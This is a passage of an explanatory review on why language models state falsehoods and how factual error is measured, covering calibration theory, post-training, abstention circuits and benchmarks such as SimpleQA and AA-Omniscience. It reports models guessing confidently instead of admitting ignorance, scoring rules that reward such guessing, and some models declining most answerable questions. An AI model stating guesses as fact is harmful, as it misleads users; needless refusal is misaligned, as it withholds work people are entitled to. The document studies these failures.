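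Training text repeats the capitals of countries, such as Paris for France, as often as it repeats facts like Einstein's birthday. The singleton rate for capitals is therefore close to zero, and so is the lower bound on the error rate. A lower bound of zero permits any error rate, but in practice models rarely get capitals wrong.

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), using controlled simulations where they set the share of facts that appear once. Hallucination started at about zero and rose roughly linearly with that share. They also deliberately worsened the calibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the total, which in some cases halved hallucination. This is consistent with the theorem, because a larger δ lowers the bound.

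### Errors with other causes

Fabricated references don't fit the account so far. A typical paper should appear many times in the training text, because authors, journals and archives all list it online and other researchers cite it. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet fabricated references were among the most notorious errors of the early chatbots.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself is the cause, because a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database would. Statisticians call this a poor model, meaning one that can't represent the facts well or hasn't been fitted to them well. The explanation is plausible, and it agrees with the finding by Gravel and colleagues that most of ChatGPT's fabricated medical references combined real researchers with real journals, as a system might if it stored the names but not the links between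 them. Still, Kalai and colleagues offer it only as a possibility and did not test it experimentally. Obscure papers with few citations may also be more like birthdays than they allow, in that both are arbitrary facts that appear too rarely in the training data to be learned reliably.

Some language models make errors because their design is too limited. Until the 1990s, many models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model can't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" that determines the answer is too far back. Given equal numbers of each kind of sentence, it must get at least half of them wrong, however much text it was trained on.

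A modern example is miscounting letters. OpenAI reports that in ten separate attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Language models handle text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The error came from the way the model represents words, so adding more text about spelling would have been a clumsy remedy.

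The preprint lists three more causes. Some questions are too hard for any computer to answer in a reasonable time, such as what a well-encrypted message says. Others are unlike anything in the training text. Asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a model may answer wrongly because the question resembles a more familiar one. The third cause is false training text, which led to the knuckle-cracking answer and the claims about the invented disease bixonimania. Neither theorem explains these errors, because the proof assumes that the training text contains nothing false. When it does, the researchers expect error rates above their bounds.

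Other assumptions limit what the theory can establish about real chatbots. The 20 percent singleton rate is hypothetical, not measured from real training data. The theory counts a long biography with one wrong date as an error, the same as one that is wrong throughout. It also assumes that the training data look like dialogues, with the same mix of questions that users will ask, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

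The largest gap in this explanation is that ChatGPT, Bard and Bing chat were trained further after pretraining. Such post-training can make δ large, as it apparently did for GPT-4, and the bound then permits a model that never errs. The theorem therefore explains where the tendency to state false things comes from, but it explains much less about why a finished product still has it.

### What post-training does and fails to do

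Developers can teach a model to abstain, which could in principle eliminate hallucination. Vempala said in a talk on OpenAI's preprint that there was no reason post-training could not bring hallucination "all the way down to zero". OpenAI had nevertheless named three difficulties when it launched ChatGPT, and each relates to a particular step in the model's training.

OpenAI first had human trainers write conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. It then trained the chatbot to imitate these conversations. Next, trainers ranked several replies to the same message, and the company used the rankings to build a second program, called a reward model, that predicts how highly a trainer would rank any reply. It adjusted the chatbot to produce replies with high predicted rankings, and repeated the process several times.

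The ranking step has no source of truth, so if a trainer gives the top rank to a reply that cites an invented paper, the reward model learns to score such replies highly. OpenAI also noted that trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Longer answers usually make more claims, so this preference probably reduced accuracy in a chatbot that already tended to invent missing details.

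Training a model to be more cautious prevents some false answers but also loses correct ones. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of being right on each of a hundred questions. If its developers train it to decline all of them, they prevent about forty false answers and lose about sixty correct ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the questions. Kalai and colleagues remark that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. A general chatbot gets both kinds of question, and its developers have to choose how cautious to make it without knowing what is at stake for each user. Most popular tests of language models also give no credit for abstaining, so a more cautious model usually scores lower.

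Human demonstrations cause the subtlest trouble, because a model can imitate a trainer's confidence without having the knowledge behind it. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, works through the consequence. Call the hidden knowledge h and the trainer's words x. A model that imitates the words as well as possible will produce them with probability

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

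where the sum runs over everything the hidden knowledge might have been. Generating text from this formula is equivalent to picking a value of h at random, according to how likely the model finds it, and then writing as if that value were known to be true. For a birthday, h is the date. The model picks one and states it in the trainer's assured tone.

The post adds that nothing in the output marks where the model guessed. Imitation can also cause the opposite problem, by training the model to leave out facts it has learned but the trainer doesn't know. A trainer who writes "I don't know" in response to a question the model could answer correctly is training it to be needlessly cautious.

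The post argues that training by reward should correct overconfidence, because a consistently overconfident model will receive less reward. That is true only if the reward depends on accuracy, and ChatGPT's reward depended on which answers its trainers preferred.

Post-training has still helped a good deal. It accounted for most of GPT-4's improvement on common misconceptions, which the pretraining theorems don't cover. It has been less reliable with arbitrary facts. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context.

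### Inside the model

Researchers have begun to trace why a model answers a question or declines to answer it. In 2025 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognizable ideas, and followed how these features strengthen or suppress one another.

Researchers asked a model about Michael Batkin, a name it did not associate with anyone. It answered "pickleball" when they had it continue a sentence about which sport Batkin plays, as a pretrained model would. When they asked it the same question as a chatbot, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. Post-training had evidently added something that stopped it from guessing.

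A set of features promotes declining to answer, and these seem to be on by default whenever someone addresses the model as an assistant. The model can answer only when other features, which respond to people and subjects it has learned about, turn them off. Michael Jordan's name strongly activates these other features, so the refusal is suppressed and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers switched on the features for familiar subjects while asking about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

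A language model can hallucinate when a question contains a familiar name but the model lacks the answer. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. It declined to answer when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the features for familiar subjects. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy as well.

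This account explains one sort of error well, and it suggests that models may be more likely to state false things about moderately famous people than about complete unknowns. But it rests on a few prompts to one model. The researchers had to activate features far above their normal levels to get clear effects. Activating the features for unfamiliar names also failed to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

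Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same choice in ten smaller, publicly downloadable models from five developers. They used questions that should lead a model to abstain. Some have no definite answer, some come with a passage that does not contain the answer, and some need several documents, one of which the researchers had removed. They included answerable questions for comparison.

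The researchers took their measurement before the model wrote anything, when it had a score for every possible first word. They subtracted the score of the most likely first word of an abstention, such as "Unsure", from that of the most likely first word of an answer. A positive result means the model leans toward answering. In 97.6 percent of cases, the result correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain.

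The models did distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Given one of each at random, they leaned more strongly toward answering the answerable one about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Even so, they leaned toward answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11 percent for the best model to 41 percent for the worst.

To find out which parts of a model were responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave each component an adjustable setting and used a training procedure to adjust all the settings at once. Typically, only about 5 percent of the components mattered. A language model processes its input through a series of layers, and the components that favor answering tended to act in the earlier ones. The components that favor abstaining acted later, as a correction, and were often too weak to reverse the earlier lean toward answering.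 The researchers also trained a small separate program to decide whether to answer, based on the activity of these components. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own, and it declined answerable questions much less often.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a failure of control rather than knowledge, since the warning signs were there and the model answered anyway. That seems right for the questions they used, but their results are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Anthropic's. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default and familiarity overrode that default, while in these ten models the push to answer came first. The models, methods and questions differ, so both accounts may be correct. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't use questions like the title of Kalai's dissertation, where an answer exists but the model doesn't have it, and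 the components that detect a missing document may not detect a fact missing from the model's memory.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design, training data or prompts. This conclusion is much broader than any of the research above supports.

The proof uses a classic method from the theory of infinite sets. One lists every possible model and every possible question in order, then invents a set of correct answers. The correct answer to question 1 is anything other than what model 1 replies, the correct answer to question 2 is anything other than what model 2 replies, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question, and a small change to the construction makes each wrong about infinitely many.

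The mathematics is sound, but Xu and colleagues chose the correct answers in their proof so that the models would get them wrong. They don't show that facts about this world, such as birthdays and capitals, are of that kind. They also define hallucination as any departure from the single correct output, which is much broader than a plausible false statement. They give examples of tasks that existing models must fail, such as listing every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet. There are more than a million strings of length 20. A model that gives up on the list has failed at a computation, and most users would not call that a hallucination.

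OpenAI replies that a model can abstain. Anyone could build a system that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but argue that a model that answers some questions outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". The calculator answers such a question whenever it adds two numbers nobody has given it before. It would be wrong in a conceivable world where 3 + 8 is not 11, but users seem to have little reason to care about that world.

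In the example of the single unknown birthday, suppose the source text always gives the date and the model always says "I don't know". The model's output is then as different from the text as possible, so δ rises to 1 and the bound in Theorem 1 falls below zero. The model makes no errors because it no longer imitates its source. OpenAI therefore limits its claim that errors are inevitable to well-calibrated pretrained models.

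In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem, and even prove a slightly stronger version, but deny that it matters in practice. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, and almost nobody asks one. The researchers prove that with enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be, developers can make the probability of a hallucination as small as they like. They argue that when a real chatbot hallucinates too often, its data or its algorithm is to blame.

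"Enough" here may mean an impractical amount of text. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the structure of language or of the facts, which makes their theorem very general but leaves a model little to learn from besides examples. OpenAI similarly says that a model that matched its source text perfectly would make no errors but would need a prohibitive amount of text. For arbitrary facts, that text may not be available, since many people's birthdays appear nowhere in public.

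The practical limit is therefore on how wide a range of subjects a model can discuss without error. OpenAI cites two other theoretical studies, by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which found that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. The systems that developers were selling in 2022 and 2023 would discuss any subject, unlike the calculator with a database, which is never wrong but can discuss almost nothing.

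## How is factual error measured with short questions?

The simplest way to measure how often a model states false things is to ask it questions with short, known answers and count the wrong answers. A grader can easily mark thousands of short answers, which is much harder with pages of prose. The difficult part is deciding how to score "I don't know". Three well-known tests, from 2021, 2024 and 2025, score it differently, and the choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking of models.

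### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) created *TruthfulQA* to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested the first batch on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, removed the questions it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. GPT-3's answer that cracking the knuckles may lead to arthritis comes from this test.

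Lin and colleagues judged each answer against the literal truth, so "Libras have friendly personalities" would count as false. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would therefore score 100 percent for truthfulness, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

With the instructions that helped it most, GPT-3 answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, but only 21 percent both truthfully and informatively. A person with internet access scored 94 and 87 percent on the same measures, spending about two minutes on each of 250 questions. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

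Lin and colleagues suspected that larger models reproduce their training text more closely, including its superstitions. To check whether the wording of the questions might have confused the larger models instead, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. The larger models did better on those questions, which is fairly good evidence for their explanation. They also expected further training to help more than size alone, as it later did with GPT-4.

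TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the tests that modern models have saturated, meaning that strong models score too high to be told apart. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, because the true and false options differed in style. The test's creators responded in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar length and format, and judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably did about as well on it as a person. Even in this version, according to *judging by the cover*, six surface features, such as word count and the number of negations, help to tell the true answers from the false ones.

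### SimpleQA

Misconceptions are only one source of error, and by 2024 the older trivia tests had become too easy. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's replacement, SimpleQA. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each is supposed to have a single indisputable answer that will not change.

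OpenAI had one trainer write each question and link to a web page that supported the answer. The trainer could keep the question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, answered it wrong. A second trainer then answered it independently, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. The test is therefore hard by design, and failing 60 percent of it does not mean a model is wrong 60 percent of the time in ordinary use.

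A ChatGPT model compares each reply with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if hedged. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, they disagreed with the grader on two.

| Model (2024) | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |
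| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% |

GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also gave far more wrong answers, because it almost never abstained.

Wei and colleagues also measured calibration by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage. Models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated it. How often a model repeated an answer was a better guide to whether the answer was correct. When the researchers asked o1-preview the same question 100 times, its most common answer was correct about as often as its frequency suggested.

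### Several meanings of "hallucination rate"

Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and skips 5. Model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and skips 50.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers ÷ all questions) | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 45% | 10% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions attempted | 47% | 20% |
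| Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 90% | 17% |
| Points, losing 1 per wrong answer | 5 | 30 |
| Points, losing 3 per wrong answer | −85 | 10 |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B does better on every other measure. The two models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.29 points, and B is ahead at any higher penalty.

The three error rates divide the number of false answers by different totals. Dividing by all questions gives the chance that a user who asks one of them will receive a false answer. Dividing by attempts gives the chance that an answer the model gives is false. Dividing by the questions not answered correctly gives the share of those questions on which the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

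Researchers have used "hallucination rate" for more than one of these measures. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues use it for wrong answers as a share of all questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses it for wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly. Model A's hallucination rate is therefore 45 percent by the first definition and 90 percent by the second.

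Artificial Analysis' version can also rise when a model improves. If Model B learned the answers to 30 of the questions it had skipped, it would have 70 right, 10 wrong and 20 skipped. It would give no more wrong answers than before, but its rate would rise from 17 to 33 percent because the denominator would be smaller.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis released its own test in November 2025, designed to penalize wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and revises or discards ambiguous ones. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the system revised it to specify a Privy Council case from 2020. The company also tries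 the questions on models from many developers to keep the test difficult.

The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right figure is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partially correct. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of answers in those four groups, the two main measures are:

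Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. Of the 36 models in the first round, only three scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39 percent, but their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 percent, respectively.

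Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from every question would have ranked fourth on the index. They call this a limitation of the index, but it also describes the models fairly. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, most of the models did more harm than good on questions this hard.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent. Subtracting the index from the accuracy shows that the model answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. The same subtraction gives about 31 percent for Claude 4.1 Opus in 2025, on an easier set of questions.

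However, the company's own measure, the hallucination rate, rose from 48 percent for Claude 4.1 Opus to roughly 57 percent for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 failed to answer only about 21 percent of the questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to more than half of those. It would be accurate to report either that the best model's false answers had fallen by more than half in a year or that its hallucination rate had risen.

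Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon now have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8 percent. A model with a low rate rarely gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but it may still answer few questions correctly. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates, 26 percent, but answered only 16 percent of the questions correctly.

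### Why accuracy rewards guessing

When a test measures only accuracy, a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero, so even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right is worth making. The theory of pretraining errors explains why models start out stating false things. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring helps explain why models still do so after post-training. Developers choose training data and methods partly by test scores, and a technique that replaces guesses with abstentions lowers those scores.

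"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten tests used by four influential leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may score "I don't know" lower than an answer containing hallucinations, because its instructions give an unhelpful reply 3 or 4 points out of 10 and a fair reply with factual errors 5 or 6.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent of the questions correctly and 76.8 percent incorrectly, while its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent incorrectly. Ranking the two by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

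The usual remedy, which school exams have long used, is to take away points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has probability q of being right, its average score for answering is:

q × 1 − (1 − q) × L = q(1 + L) − L

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score for answering is above zero, which happens when q is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50 percent, a penalty of 3 at 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 at 90 percent. To get the best score, a model therefore needs to be well calibrated, because it has to estimate whether each answer's chance of being correct is above the threshold.

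OpenAI first tried a different compromise for SimpleQA, an F-score that is the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the lower number) of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right. Models A and B would get 51 and 53 percent. But the F-score still rewards guessing. It equals twice the number of right answers divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted, so one more guess raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. For Model B, that is any chance above about 27 percent. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this loophole and suggested a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead, although its size would be somewhat arbitrary. With a penalty of 9, none of the models they tested would have scored above zero.

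*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) averages over all possible penalties for a wrong answer instead of choosing one. The model gives an answer and a confidence, s. For every threshold from 0 to 100 percent, the method counts the answer if s is at least that high and otherwise treats it as an abstention. The average score is s for a right answer and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore loses about 0.2 points at 50 percent confidence, 1.4 at 90 percent and 3.6 at 99 percent.

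All twelve models tested scored below zero on SimpleQA, so anyone who relied on the models' stated confidence would have done better to ignore their answers. The twelve included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 but not the strongest models of 2026.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

Penalizing wrong answers without stating the penalty in the prompt is a little unfair, since the right amount of caution depends on the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are test questions that include the scoring for wrong answers and abstentions. The same model should then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain more often when the penalty is high.

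They tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models from 2025, to see whether each way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple technique against hallucination. With this technique, the model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The table gives average scores per question, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention.

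| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
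| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column shows the ordinary accuracy score. The check lowers this score for every model, even though it reduces wrong answers, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would leave it out. When the question states the rule, the check improves every model's result, whether the penalty is 0, 1, 3 or 9.

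The experiment is persuasive about accuracy but less so about the value of stating the rule. A penalty of 1 was enough to make the check worthwhile for all four models, whether or not the question mentioned the penalty. The check that helped in the third column was also different. The rule there did not allow the model to abstain, so the researchers had it choose the better of its two answers instead.

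Stating the rule did change how the models behaved without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. GPT-5-mini had trailed o4-mini on ordinary accuracy, but it moved slightly ahead, 21.8 percent to 20.2, when the question included an instruction to guess. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models in the main experiment scored below zero without the check. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough to keep their scores above zero.

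Kalai and colleagues themselves raise the more basic difficulty that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could do well with open rubrics and still guess too much when a user simply asks for someone's birthday.

Training a model to follow a stated threshold has also proved difficult. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) found why an earlier attempt failed. The training method compared several answers to the same question and divided their rewards by how much they varied. When a group contained only right and wrong answers, this division canceled out the size of the penalty, so the resulting rewards were the same whether the target was 10 or 90 percent.

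He and colleagues removed the division and limited the largest penalties to keep training stable. Across eight tests, raising the target from 10 to 90 percent increased the share of questions on which a small model abstained from about 19 to 49 percent. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from about 68 to 81 percent. The model had learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy still fell well short of 90 percent.

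Epoch AI, a research group, has used a stated scoring rule to encourage models to guess. It runs SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of the questions when it received them without further instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent. In August 2026 the group started telling models that "this is a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty. Among the models it retested, the average abstention rate fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent. This makes it easier to compare what models know, but the scores no longer show whether a model would have admitted that it didn't know an answer.

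### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

A test can also contain errors. To check SimpleQA, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 answers incorrect. Wei and colleagues attributed 15 of these to the grader, 13 to the trainer and 28 to the test itself, which suggests that about 3 percent of the questions are faulty. One faulty question asked what year an exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car was displayed there in two different years. Outside checkers disagreed with 6 to 7 percent of TruthfulQA's answers, although Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these disagreements came from the checkers' own mistakes.

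Haas and colleagues at Google found more problems with SimpleQA when they revised it into the 1,000-question SimpleQA Verified. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. It also demanded too much precision. One model answered that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, and the original grader marked it wrong because the answer key had 2,111,578. The new version accepts answers within a range.

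After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions left, and they dropped 145 of these, or 12 percent, as ambiguous or in conflict with other sources. That is four times OpenAI's estimate, probably in part because they had earlier favored questions that three leading models all got wrong. Any test that selects questions this way will tend to collect ones with wrong answer keys, since models are likely to be marked wrong on them. Bad questions hardly matter when models score 40 percent, but if a model scored 95 percent on a test with 3 percent bad questions, those questions might account for more than half of its apparent errors.

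Scores on the revised test have risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1 percent accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of the rise on any public test could come from leaks, in which questions and answers get into a model's training text. The model can then reproduce those answers without answering much else about the subject accurately. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with SimpleQA Verified and a Chinese model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Artificial Analysis published only 600 of its original 6,000 questions, so scores on public and private questions can be compared. Across 86 models in October 2026, the average index was 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones. Training on the public questions should have raised the scores on them, so leaks do not seem to have inflated the results much.

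### Testing without web search

Testers usually run SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience with web search turned off. Haas and colleagues found that models with search and other tools got nearly everything right on SimpleQA Verified, so with tools on, the test would mostly measure whether a model can look things up. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also includes a set of questions to test what models can recall without search. Wikipedia supports all the answers, and models have probably seen it in training, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a failure of recall than a gap in the training text.

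Recall still matters when a model can search. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a question about "MCP". A model that doesn't know this means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Still, a chatbot with search should make far fewer errors on short factual questions than these tests report. It may also make errors that the tests can't detect, such as the wrong figures Bing gave while citing Gap's earnings report.

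Accuracy on short questions is also a poor guide to accuracy in longer writing. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) put the same factual questions to 16 models, first on their own and then as part of a more complex request. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life.

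## How is factual error measured in long answers and summaries?

A grader can mark a short answer right or wrong, but a biography may make thirty claims, most of them true. Failing the whole text over one wrong date would give it the same grade as a biography that is false throughout. Grading each sentence has much the same problem. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that about 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supports with claims that it does not. Most tests of long answers therefore split the text into single claims and check each one.

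### One claim at a time

Min and colleagues picked 183 people who had Wikipedia pages and asked each model to "Tell me a bio of" each person. They set aside the replies in which the model declined. For the rest, a language model drafted a list of "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labeled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score for one biography is:

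f = supported claims / all claims

A model's FActScore is the average of f over all the biographies it agreed to write.

Suppose a model writes the following about an invented botanist who has a Wikipedia page: "Elena Marsh was a Canadian botanist, born in Halifax in 1902. She studied at McGill University, discovered two species of fern and won the Hartwell Medal in 1951." An annotator would check the eight claims in this passage against that page.

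| Claim | Wikipedia page | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh was Canadian | Canadian | Yes |
| She was a botanist | Botanist | Yes |
| She was born in Halifax | Halifax | Yes |
| She was born in 1902 | 1912 | No |
| She studied at McGill | McGill | Yes |
| She discovered two species of fern | No mention of ferns | No |
| She won the Hartwell Medal | Won the medal | Yes |
| She won it in 1951 | 1957 | No |

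The page supports five of the eight claims, so the biography scores 62.5 percent. The claim about ferns might still be true. In the real study, annotators rejected a statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity because his page did not mention it. Every claim has equal weight, so getting Marsh's profession wrong would lower the score as much as getting the year of her medal wrong. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the test, also weights claims equally.

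By this measure, InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent and ChatGPT 58.3 percent. Perplexity, which searched the web, scored 71.5 percent, although it could have scored 100 percent by copying the right Wikipedia page. Its citations did not help identify errors, because they appeared in 36.0 percent of its supported sentences and 37.6 percent of its unsupported ones.

ChatGPT's score fell from about 80 percent for the people who appear most often in training text to 16 percent for the rarest, as the theory of arbitrary facts would predict. All three systems also did worse toward the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies open with well-known facts, such as nationality, and that an early error can lead to later ones, an effect that a test with short questions would miss.

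### Credit for saying little

A model that wrote only "Elena Marsh was a Canadian botanist" would score 100 percent, even if it declined to write about anyone else. Martin Monperrus, a researcher who tests models on his own biography, found a real example. One model replied that there was no widely recognized figure of that name, which he accepts as correct, and gave no biographical information. The reply contained no false claims, but it didn't help anyone who wanted to know about him.

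Omissions can also mislead. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession after being excluded from it. They recommend publishing the score alongside the share of requests a model declined and its average number of claims. GPT-4, for example, scored about the same as ChatGPT but made 61 claims per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37, and declined slightly less often.

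In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere released LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers, and SAFE, a method for grading the answers. Their score takes omissions into account. The tester chooses a number, K, of supported claims that a reader would want. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1, and the final score is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of the answer's claims that are supported. With K set to 8, the longer biography of Marsh gets 62.5 percent and the single sentence gets 40 percent. With K set to 2, the biography gets 77 percent and the sentence gets 100 percent. The right K depends on how much a reader wants to know, and the method counts supported claims equally, whether or not they are important.

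### Checking claims against the web

Wikipedia covers few subjects in as much detail as a long answer may, so SAFE has a language model search the web for evidence on each claim. OpenAI used a similar procedure for GPT-5, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It had o3, an earlier model that reasons before it answers, list every factual claim relevant to the question. Another copy of o3, with a web browser, then checked the claims ten at a time and marked each one true, false or unsure.

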